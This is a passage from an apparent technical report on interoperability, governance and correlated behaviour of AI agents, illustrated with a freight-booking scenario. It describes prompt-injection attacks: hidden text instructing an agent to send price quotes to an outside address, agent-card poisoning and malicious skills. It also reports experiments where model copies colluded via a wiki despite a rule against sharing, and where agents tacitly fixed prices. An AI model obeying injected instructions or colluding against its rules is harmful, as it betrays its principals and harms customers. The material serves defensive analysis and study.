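| Membership | Admission, removal and roles | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation | Turns, challenges and responses | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Quorum, rounds and counting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent | Keeping minority views in the decision record | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
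| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit | Tamper-evident logs that allow reconstruction | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

ACP and ERC-8004 scored 2 out of 12, MCP and A2A scored 1, and ANP scored 0, where each supported feature counts for two points and each partially supported feature counts for one. The most reliable finding is that none of the five protocols supports voting or dissent, even partially.

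A2A's score in the human escalation row seems too low. A task that pauses for authorisation can wait for a person's approval, and an agent in the middle of a chain can pass the request up to whoever gave it the work. Kang and Diponegoro also wanted the protocol to state what triggers escalation, such as low confidence, but by their own definition a mechanism without a trigger ought to earn "partial". MCP's one point is now doubtful, because they awarded it partly for keeping a record of each session between agent and tool, and the July version removed sessions.

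Kang and Diponegoro's entry for ACP also describes work that ended when IBM merged it into A2A in August 2025. They credit ACP with message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. The forwarder and the port operator could have used these, but A2A doesn't have them.

### Whether a protocol should count votes

Kang and Diponegoro illustrate the gap with five agents that must decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. The agents use messages to admit a sceptical reviewer, keep votes sealed until everyone has voted, record the reviewer's dissent and send the case to a vice-president if average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A could carry these messages today, but without interpreting them, so nothing in the protocol would stop one member's software from opening the votes early. They argue that if the protocol defined the messages, companies could share tools and audit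 formats and would not each have to build their own version. A2A accepts extensions that could do this, but they found that nobody had proposed one for governance in more than six months.

That may reflect a lack of demand. The storage request needed no vote, because the port operator decides about its yard and the forwarder about its money. When a group does need to vote, the hardest question is how to allocate the votes, which has to be settled before any messages are exchanged. If each instance in the freight example had a vote, the forwarder would hold 400 of the 600 votes and always win, and hundreds of near-identical judgements would be counted as independent opinions. With one vote per company, any two companies could outvote the third. Software can apply either rule, but only the companies can choose between them, presumably in a contract.

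MCP's maintainers are shrinking the protocol's core. In July they removed sessions, marked several features for retirement and moved long-running tasks into an optional extension. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports that extensions now have their own maintainers and version cycle. Freight companies that wanted voting could write an extension for it without imposing it on everyone else.

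Escalation and audit are better candidates for a common standard. In almost any transaction, one side may need to know that a deal is waiting for a person's approval, and both may need to compare records after a dispute. Votes matter only to standing groups, which have to write their own rules anyway.

### One word with two meanings

The ambiguous "deadline" that Reid and colleagues describe could cause a forwarder to send papers late. Suppose the port's agent writes "deadline: 14 December, 16:00", meaning the time in Singapore when the office stops accepting papers. The forwarder's agent reads it as the ship's departure, in German time. Singapore is seven hours ahead of Germany in December, so papers sent from Hamburg at 15:00 arrive six hours late. A JSON Schema check would pass the message because the field is present and contains a valid date and time.

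The remedy is to give each meaning its own field and require a time zone. The shipping industry already has much of this vocabulary. The Digital Container Shipping Association, an industry standards group, publishes separate codes for the documentation cut-off and the container delivery cut-off. The Agentic AI Foundation has a group compiling a glossary of agent terms, but deployments can't use definitions of "agent" or "handoff" to work out when a port office closes.

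Before anyone commits, the receiving agent should also send the terms back in its own words, for example "papers reach Singapore by 09:00 German time; the ship leaves at 15:00". Ordinary software can then compare these times with those in the original message. Asking another instance of the same model whether the original message was clear is a weaker check, because instances of the same model tend to miss the same problems.

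### A spending limit that changed during the negotiation

At 09:00 the forwarder's agent checks how much it may spend on one deal, finds a limit of $20,000, and begins negotiating over the 40 containers. At 09:20 the finance manager cuts the limit to $10,000. At 09:35 the agent accepts a price of $14,000. This is within the limit the agent read, but it commits the company to $4,000 more than the new limit allows.

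The total damage depends on how long agents keep using an old limit. Suppose the forwarder's instances together close 12 deals an hour for between $10,000 and $20,000, averaging $14,000. If they refresh the limit once an hour, they could close up to 12 deals after the cut, exceeding the new limit by a total of 12 × $4,000 = $48,000. If they refresh it every five minutes, the expected number of these deals falls to at most one, and the expected excess to at most $4,000.

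A better rule is to check the limit just before committing. The agent asks the company's approval system to authorise $14,000 for this offer, the system checks the current limit, and the agent sends the acceptance only if the system approves. Here the system would reject the request, and the agent would have to find a cheaper option or ask the finance manager.

A shared budget also needs a safeguard against simultaneous requests. If $10,000 remains for the day, two instances could both check the balance at 09:35, find enough money, and each spend $8,000. To prevent this, the approval system has to check the balance and deduct the amount in a single step, as a bank does when a hotel places a hold on a guest's card.

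The protocols cover only part of this. An OAuth permission usually names a kind of action, such as creating a booking, and includes an amount only if the operators add one. Tabata explains that MCP's current version clarifies how an agent can renew its access during long tasks and keep its earlier permissions when it asks for wider ones. Both help an agent finish a job that takes days, but neither checks whether the finance manager has changed a limit since the job began. A2A comes closer to requiring such a check. Ghumare reports that an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task.

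The port operator can't see the forwarder's internal limit and may insist on its $14,000. In many countries a court would ask whether the port operator could reasonably have believed that the forwarder's agent had authority. To avoid this dispute, the port's agent could refuse any acceptance that lacks a fresh approval signed by the forwarder's system that states the offer number and amount.

### Instructions hidden in a partner's message

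Suppose someone adds a line in tiny white type to a packing list, telling any AI system that reads it to send the shipment's price quotes to an outside address. The broker's agent copies the line into its summary for the forwarder. The forwarder's agent then receives the instruction in a message with a known partner's valid signature, which proves that the broker sent the message but not that the broker wrote the instruction.

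Attackers can exploit agent cards in a similar way. Ghumare describes two attacks identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted company's card and changes only the network address. In "context poisoning", the attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions and examples, which the other side's model reads when deciding whom to ask. Signature checks can catch the altered address but not instructions hidden in a card that belongs to the attacker.

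Operators also deliberately install instructions written by strangers. A "skill", in the format Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025, is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Developers have published a million skills, and users have installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). An attacker doesn't need to disguise the instructions in a malicious skill, because the agent is supposed to follow them.

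Such attacks take less effort when the deployments share a model, because a sentence that deceives the broker's copy has a good chance of deceiving the forwarder's and the port operator's too. Operators can't count on the model to ignore the sentence, but they can limit the damage by separating the instance that reads outside documents from the one that can act. The reading instance has no tools and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as container number, weight and customs code. Ordinary software checks the values and passes the form to the instance that makes bookings. This blocks the hidden line because no field can hold it, but it also blocks legitimate remarks such as "left door damaged", so a person has to read whatever doesn't fit. Adding a field for general comments would save that work, but it would also let the attack through again.

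### Private data in ordinary messages

To arrange storage, the port operator needs each container's number, size, weight and any hazard class. It would be easiest for the forwarder's agent to send the whole shipment file, but that also shows what the buyer in São Paulo paid and who made the parts. The port operator also works for competing forwarders, and its agent may still have this forwarder's messages in its context when it answers those competitors. A2A lets the forwarder keep its agent's memory private, but doesn't restrict what the agent writes in a message.

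The safest control is a list of the fields that may be sent to each type of partner. Software outside the model should enforce the list, because a persuasive partner can get the model to ignore an instruction to be discreet. Instead of sending a document, the agent can send a link that requires a login. The forwarder can then close access when the job ends, though it can't retrieve copies that the port operator has already made. Some data may also need a legal basis to leave the country, which the list can't provide.

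Ghumare gives two further rules for the receiving side. The port's agent should show a task only to callers who have a right to see it, even if others have its number. It should also give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist as for one the caller may not see. Otherwise a rival could try one number after another and learn which shipments are real. Passwords and access keys need a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read the messages.

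### Who maintains the protocols

The same organisation now maintains both main protocols, MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) in December 2025, with MCP among its first projects. OpenAI co-founded it with Anthropic and the payments company Block, and named Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Bloomberg and Cloudflare as supporters. A2A joined on 17 August 2026, and by 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had ten projects.

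These protocols depend on older standards from other bodies. A2A signs its cards with a method that the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised, and MCP's permission system uses several of the task force's OAuth documents. The World Wide Web Consortium defined the decentralised identifiers that ANP uses. A2A and MCP both send their data over ordinary web connections, so most companies can use their existing network equipment and login systems.

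A newer group with some of the same members has a different aim. In a joint letter, Interoperable Context (2026), dated 7 December, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion say they want customers to be able to move their instructions, skills and documents from one company's agent to another's. The letter says that conversation histories and memories may reasonably stay private. It commits the four companies to adopting existing standards, including MCP and Agent Skills, and to developing new ones where none exist. It sets no rules for messages between agents, so it would help a broker change its AI supplier but would not help it negotiate with the port operator.

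China's seven national standards of June 2026 set out how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use tools, according to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026). MCP and A2A together cover most of the same functions but leave the choice of identity system to the operators. The Chinese standards tie these functions to the country's registration system.

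### Converging formats and separate registries

Companies are converging on common formats. IBM gave up a competing protocol, and Google and Anthropic moved theirs, A2A and MCP, to the Linux Foundation. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, and programmers download MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month.

Alibaba was one of four contributors to the foundation in October, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which isolates untrusted code written by agents so that it can't damage the machine running it. This shows that a large Chinese developer is willing to work within an American-led foundation. But it is weak evidence that Chinese developers would cooperate on messages between agents, which OpenSandbox doesn't handle, and Alibaba doesn't decide what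 the Chinese government will require.

Even companies that choose the same protocol may be unable to connect for a while. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format, so software written for version 0.3 can't read the new messages without a compatibility mode. The official JavaScript kit didn't support version 1.0 until four months later. An agent that receives a message with no version number must treat it as 0.3. The forwarder and the port operator could both support A2A and still be unable to exchange a booking until one of them updated its software or the port operator offered both versions.

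Differences between countries' message formats are also fairly easy to bridge. A forwarder dealing with Shanghai could run a gateway, a program that translates between A2A and the Chinese format, as long as each field in one format has an equivalent in the other. A gateway doesn't resolve differences in registration or legal recognition, so countries are most likely to split into blocs over those, even as their messages become more alike.

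## Predicting what identical deployments do without communicating

Instances of one model can act alike without communicating because the same weights, given the same text, assign nearly the same probability to each possible next token, whoever owns the servers. Their outputs can still differ because the serving software usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities.

Different instructions can make instances with the same weights behave less alike. Suppose a strike closes the terminal in Singapore, and the freight model has to choose another port. Under the forwarder's instructions, it picks Port Klang 80% of the time and Tanjung Pelepas 20%. Two of the forwarder's instances then agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A rival forwarder's instructions might stress cost, and its copy might then pick Port Klang only 30% of the time. One instance from each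 company would then agree with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this probability, which they call the agreement rate, for 16 models. They asked each model 50 times to name any example from each of 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a disease, with no reward for matching anyone. Two instances of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. Two different models agreed 36% of the time, so buying from another developer removes only some of the similarity.

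### How many independent judgements a group provides

Agreement between deployments is dangerous when many of them make the same mistake at once. The usual measure of this risk is the correlation between their errors, r, which is 0 when two deployments' errors are independent and 1 when the two always fail together. Suppose each company's deployment misreads 5% of shipping notices and r is 0.3. If the forwarder's copy misreads a notice, the chance that the port operator's copy misreads it too is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 34%, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

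The same number shows how little a second opinion is worth. Let N deployments judge one question, each with probability p of being right, and score every judgement 1 or 0. If the errors are independent, the average score has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. With correlated errors the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Dividing N by that factor gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally precise:

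effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 100 deployments at r = 0.3, the effective number is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. The 600 instances in the freight example would also count as about 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r. Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s because people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for converting the effective number into the accuracy of a majority vote. If each of 100 deployments is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is almost always right. At r = 0.3, it is right only about 78% of the time. The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is only roughly true of the freight companies' deployments. The forwarder's 400 instances share instructions as well as weights, so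 they probably resemble one another more than they resemble the broker's retrained copy.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3, even between models from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models sorting software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

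The most extreme figure comes from Zhang (2026), *Unanimously Bullish*, which collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks. It found a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Nearly all the calls compared were unanimous recommendations to buy, which are bound to be right or wrong together. The comparison also leaves out days when any of the three recommended holding, which probably exaggerates the agreement. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were to sell, but they seldom fell on days when both other models recommended buying or selling. The result still shows that r depends on the task as much as on the models, so the freight companies can't take their value of r from a published study.

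### Why "60% agreement" is not the correlation

The best-known figure on shared mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33%. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

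The 0.6 should not be used as r in the formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, while r measures whether they fail on the same questions. If two models fail on unrelated questions, r is 0, but they could still choose the same wrong option whenever both fail. If they fail on exactly the same questions, r is 1, but they would agree only 33% of the time if each picked at random among the three wrong options.

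Operators need both measures, because comparing two deployments' answers reveals a shared failure only if their wrong answers differ. However, some of the measured agreement isn't error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the test was faulty.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random and 75% if they had all used a single ranking. Some of the applicants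 rejected everywhere were presumably unsuited to the job, but the others got no interview despite being suited to it.

### Focal points

Sometimes instances have a reason to make the same choice, and they can then try to predict what the others will choose. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this in people in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two strangers who must meet in Paris without arranging a place may both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to find it the obvious choice. Such an option is called a focal point.

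Ballestero and colleagues repeated their questions with a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and then with a reward for giving a different one.

| | Two people | Two instances of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

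The models changed their answers when they had to match another player. Asked for any positive number, they said 1 in 5.8% of answers, but when they had to match, they said it in 78.8%. The bottom row is the worrying one for a port during a strike, where the forwarders' agents would do better to spread out. When told to differ, the models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. Results varied widely between models, with instances of DeepSeek-R1 matching 11% of the time and instances of Gemma 3 27B matching 93%.

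### Up to 128 copies in one quiz

Two-player games can't show what happens when there are many copies. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of copies from 2 to 128 in a game modelled on two incidents earlier in 2026 in which AI agents used shared web resources as message boards. All copies take the same four-question quiz. Each has private notes with the answers to two questions, and other copies have the answers to the remaining two. The answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training.

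The copies can also use a wiki that has no search function or list of pages, so a copy sees a page only if it types the exact title. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and don't mention that the other players are copies of the same model. An answer can pass from one copy to another only if both happen to choose the same title, which makes the title a focal point. The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies get right after reading them on a page written by another copy.

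Averaged over five models, the success rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Much of the rise is simple probability, because half of the copies hold the answer and a copy that needs it has to match only one of them. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of having posted the answer under the title that the copy tries. The copy then succeeds 5% of the time with one holder, 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) with eight, and about 96% with 64. The measured rates rose more slowly, partly because some copies tried titles that hardly any holder used.

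With 128 copies, the rate was 13% for Qwen3-32B and 93% for Gemma 3 27B. The Qwen models differed mainly in how often a copy that held an answer posted it. Across 14 models tested in groups of 16, higher scores on a standard knowledge test were not associated with more collusion.

Tan and colleagues also ran those 14 models without the sentence that forbids sharing. That rule reduced collusion in eight models, made no clear difference in four, and slightly increased it in two. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55% of cases without the rule and never with it. Copies of Gemma colluded in 62% of cases without it and 73% with it. An operator therefore can't assume that a written prohibition that worked on another model will work on its own model.

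Mixing two models made coordination harder. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma 64%, but one copy of each did so only 5% of the time. Groups split evenly between the two models colluded less than the average of the two unmixed groups, by 15 points with 4 copies and 6 points with 16. However, the mixed group of 16 still colluded slightly more than 16 copies of Qwen3-8B alone.

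The behaviour of pairs predicted collusion rates for groups of up to 16 copies, typically to within 2 points. With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted because copies were also responding to what others had written. For example, Gemma's copies posted more often after reading a crowded page. In a sense, the copies were then communicating, even though nobody had intended to connect them. For the freight companies, testing two deployments would be a simple first check, but it could miss behaviour that appears only in larger groups.

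It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to real deployments. The experiment was a toy game with one kind of question, and the largest groups contained only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Every copy also received the same instructions apart from its notes, while real operators write their own. That difference probably matters a good deal, because small changes altered the copies' choices. When Tan and colleagues removed one irrelevant number from the notes, pairs of Qwen3-8B copies chose the most popular title 62% of the time, up from 47%. Groups of 16 copies of Qwen3-32B colluded in 3% of cases on the researchers' own hardware, but in 9% through a commercial host that stored the weights at lower precision. However, real systems usually have search functions and page lists, which make it easier for agents to find one another.

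### Whether a copy should cooperate with its twin

Agents that act alike could in principle use that fact to cooperate. Suppose two rival forwarders use the freight model, and each must decide whether to hoard loading slots at the port in case it needs them later. The amounts below are the first forwarder's profits, and the rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival books only what it needs | Rival hoards |
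|---|---|---|
| Forwarder books only what it needs | $3,000 | $0 |
| Forwarder hoards | $5,000 | $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The forwarder earns more by hoarding whatever its rival does, but if both hoard, each earns $1,000 instead of the $3,000 it would earn if both refrained. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason identically should cooperate, an idea he called superrationality. He reasoned that since both will reach the same conclusion, either both will refrain or both will hoard, and each does better if both refrain.

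The argument can also work for imperfect twins. If the two agents choose alike with probability q, refraining is worth 3,000q on average and hoarding is worth 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q), so refraining is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates about the world, including the twin's choice.

Causal decision theory rejects this reasoning. The philosopher David Lewis, one of the theory's main defenders, held that an agent should count only what its act brings about. The forwarder's agent can use its similarity to the rival's agent to predict the rival's decision, but it can't change that decision, which depends on the rival's own servers and instructions. Hoarding brings $2,000 more than refraining if the rival refrains, and $1,000 more if the rival hoards.

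Supporters of the twin argument reply that AI agents differ from human prisoners because they may use the same module to decide. Asking what one copy should do while the other's choice stays fixed would then be like asking what happens if a calculation gives two different results. Causal theorists can still keep their theory by applying it to the developer's earlier decision about how to train the model. Training the model to refrain causes both copies to refrain, so the developer has a reason to train it that way even on Lewis's view.

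Programs that can read each other's code avoid the dispute, because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two such programs. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it refuses a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this:

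1. Let the statement S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If S has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The logical system can prove this conditional.
3. Löb's theorem states that any system able to prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S.
4. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

Neither can be exploited, since FairBot defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove. A version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length also works if that length is large enough. The freight agents can't currently use this method, because nobody can prove such statements about billions of weights and each operator keeps its instructions private.

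Instructions and principals also weaken the twin argument. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that language-model agents are exact copies only if they share the base model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the prompt. The three freight companies' agents share at most the base model. Because the forwarder buys storage and the port operator sells it, "do what my twin does" doesn't describe an action. Rival forwarders are in more similar positions, but one may instruct its agent to secure slots at any cost, and that agent will hoard them regardless of what its twin does. If an agent wrongly trusts its twin, the losses would fall on its principal, who may never have agreed to take that risk.

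Kundu and colleagues tested whether nine models accept the argument. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with no mention of similarity, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout and often gave the causal theorist's reason. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time when the stated similarity was 80%, but it never cooperated at 100% similarity. Two copies of one model might therefore cooperate where two copies of another would not.

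The models also judged the evidence poorly. Their responses barely depended on which test the similarity score came from, or whether it came from a test at all, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. An agent that cooperates because someone has told it that the other side is similar would be easy to exploit. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, telling models that the other players were identical copies changed agreement by only about 2 points. In Tan and colleagues' quiz, Gemma's collusion rose by 18 points in groups of four when the instructions said "copies of you" rather than "instances of the same agent", but the effect had largely disappeared in groups of 16.

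### Pricing by competing firms' agents

Cooperation between rival sellers harms their customers. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) distinguish explicit collusion, which involves meetings, agreements or messages, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match one another's moves. Tacit collusion is generally harder to address under competition law, and agents can arrive at it without being instructed to. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which price is most profitable in each situation. The sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025.

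Those experiments used identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the high prices survive when the sellers differ. Its theory starts from a seller's temptation to undercut its rival. Suppose a seller earns $10 a round while both keep prices high, $14 in a round when it undercuts the other, and $6 a round once the other retaliates permanently. Undercutting gains the seller $4 now and loses it $4 in every later round. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if the seller values the next round at least (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 6) = 50% as much as the current one. If the rival notices only half of all undercutting, the threshold rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 0.5 × 4) = 67%. Impatience and poor information should therefore both make high prices harder to sustain.

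In the experiments, two agents sold the same product, which cost them $1 per unit. Both ran a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with the same basic prompt. In each round, an agent saw its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, then set a new price. The agents couldn't send messages and weren't told how demand worked. Each setting had ten runs. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

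| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Did prices settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | Yes, after 195 rounds |
| Two agents that value only the current round | $1.47 | about 0% | Yes |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | Yes |
| One sees the rival's prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | Yes |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | No |
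| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | No |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | Yes, after 208 rounds |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | Yes, after 542 rounds |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | No |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | $1.78 | 21% | Yes, after 458 rounds |

Of the five kinds of difference, unequal patience and unequal data lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner stopped prices from settling, because the Q-learner didn't respond to the other agent's attempts to hold a steady price. A difference in model size hardly mattered; the larger model set a price early and the smaller one learned to follow it.

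The effect of adding sellers is less clear than the table suggests, because Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller competitive price, and the competitive price should fall as sellers are added. Five agents failed to settle on a common price, but under the paper's demand formula the competitive price with five sellers would be about $1.31, so a price of $1.51 is still about 15% too high. By the same formula, three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist owning all three would have charged.

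None of the settings paired language models from different developers. The two sizes in the last row were both DeepSeek models from the same base family, so the result suggests that buying a smaller version of the same model would change little, but it doesn't show whether forwarders that bought unrelated models would compete harder. Rival forwarders probably differ in their data and targets, which should weaken tacit collusion, but a shared feed of everyone's prices would remove one of those differences.

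Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, using five runs per setting. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above it when one agent was impatient and 42% above it when one lacked data, so collusion was less fragile than with the DeepSeek model. The patient pair's price of $2.31 was above the monopoly price, so both would have earned more by charging less, and high prices in such a game are therefore not proof of a well-planned cartel.

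An instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, lowered the patient pair's price to $1.04, barely above cost. Keppo and colleagues note that a firm may have little incentive to add such an instruction, and that regulators may be unable to check whether it has done so.

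## Preventing deployments from all acting at once

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so a strike at one terminal can lead every forwarder that uses the freight model to rebook through the same alternative port within seconds. Each rebooking may be sensible by itself, but the port can handle only a limited number of requests a minute and has limited space for containers.

Suppose 600 forwarders each run a deployment of the freight model, and each has one container due at the closed terminal in Singapore. All 600 deployments receive the closure notice at 09:00 and immediately request a place at Port Klang. Port Klang's booking system accepts 50 rebookings a minute and rejects the rest. If every rejected deployment tries again exactly one minute later, the system accepts the last container in the twelfth minute. By then it has received 600 + 550 + … + 50 = 3,900 requests for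 600 places. A real booking system might slow down or fail under that load.

### Random delay

The cheapest remedy is for each deployment to wait a random time before sending its request. The forwarders need to agree only on the longest wait. Since 600 ÷ 50 = 12, a window of 12 minutes looks sufficient, but it only brings the average down to the limit. Random arrivals bunch, so the number in any one minute varies around 50 with a standard deviation of

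√(600 × 1/12 × 11/12) ≈ 6.8

More than 50 requests would arrive in nearly half of the minutes. The port avoids overload only if exactly 50 arrive in each of the 12 minutes, and the chance of that is below one in ten trillion.

With a 20-minute window, the average falls to 30 requests a minute and the standard deviation to 5.3, so the limit of 50 is almost four standard deviations above the average. The chance of exceeding it in at least one of the 20 clock minutes is about 0.4%. If the port applies its limit to every stretch of 60 seconds, the chance rises to about 4%, because requests bunched across two clock minutes can then exceed the limit too.

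With this margin, the average container waits ten minutes, urgent medicines wait as long as spare tyres, and 40% of the port's booking capacity goes unused. The forwarders also have to guess how many others will respond. If 900 responded, the same window would overload the port in about one minute in five. A forwarder that skips the wait gets the first place, which tempts the others to skip it too.

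Ordinary software, with a different random seed at each operator, has to randomly choose how long each deployment waits before acting. If the model chooses the delay, many copies may choose the same one, as they did in Ballestero and colleagues' experiments even when rewarded for choosing differently.

The effect of a single random delay may also fade, because independent machines can become synchronised again. Floyd and Jacobson studied this in routers, the devices that direct internet traffic, in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994). In 1988, routers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory sent one another an update every 120 seconds, each on its own timer. Within hours of a restart after a failure, they were all sending updates at the same time.

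Floyd and Jacobson modelled how this can happen. A router prepares and sends its update, then sets its timer for the next one. If another router's update arrives in the meantime, the first router processes that too before setting its timer. When two routers' timers expire close together, the routers finish their work and restart their timers together, so they tend to coincide again in the next round. The pair has more to process than a lone router, so its cycle is slightly longer. Its timing therefore drifts relative to the other routers' until it coincides with theirs and they join the group.

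As routers are added, the change from sending at scattered times to sending all at once is abrupt. In one version of the model, with 0.11 seconds of work per message and 0.11 seconds of random variation in the timers, it happened at about nine routers. With 0.3 seconds of variation, it happened at about 22. A trial with a few deployments could therefore run smoothly even when adding one more would make the whole group act at once.

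Small random variations in timing don't prevent deployments from all acting at once. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that the routers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which took about 0.3 seconds to process an update, needed at least a second of random variation. Their simplest rule is to choose each interval at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, which for a 120-second timer means 60 to 180 seconds. They also considered timers unaffected by incoming work, but machines that start together on such timers stay synchronised.

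There is less evidence that synchronised updates cause harm than that they occur. Floyd and Jacobson found no direct proof that synchronised updates had caused operational problems on the wider internet. Some traffic to Harvard and MIT was lost every 90 seconds, but this was because routers stopped forwarding traffic while they processed large updates, which they would have done whether or not the updates were synchronised.

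Freight deployments could be coupled in the same way. If a deployment checks the port's status every ten minutes but starts each countdown only after the port responds, the timing of its checks depends on everyone else's requests. Each check and each retry therefore needs its own random delay. The terminal's reopening needs as much care as its closure. In an early version of the Sprite operating system, computers waiting for a failed file server all began recovery at once when it returned, which substantially delayed the recovery.

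### Staggered thresholds

Operators can also give their deployments different trigger points, so that only a few respond at a time as a signal worsens. Many German solar installations were once set to disconnect at the same grid frequency, 50.2 Hz, so a rise to that level could have disconnected them all at once and destabilised the grid.

The European grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and its frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers use. Until 2011, German solar plants had a switch that disconnected them at 50.2 Hz, which was harmless while there were few of them. By the time the government examined the problem, about 9 gigawatts (GW) could have shut off at once on a sunny day, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economy ministry (BMWi). The continental grid keeps about 3 GW of fast reserve for sudden losses. A small surplus of power could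 therefore have become a large shortage, even with every device working as designed. The falling frequency could then have shut off other small plants, which disconnected below 49.5 Hz.

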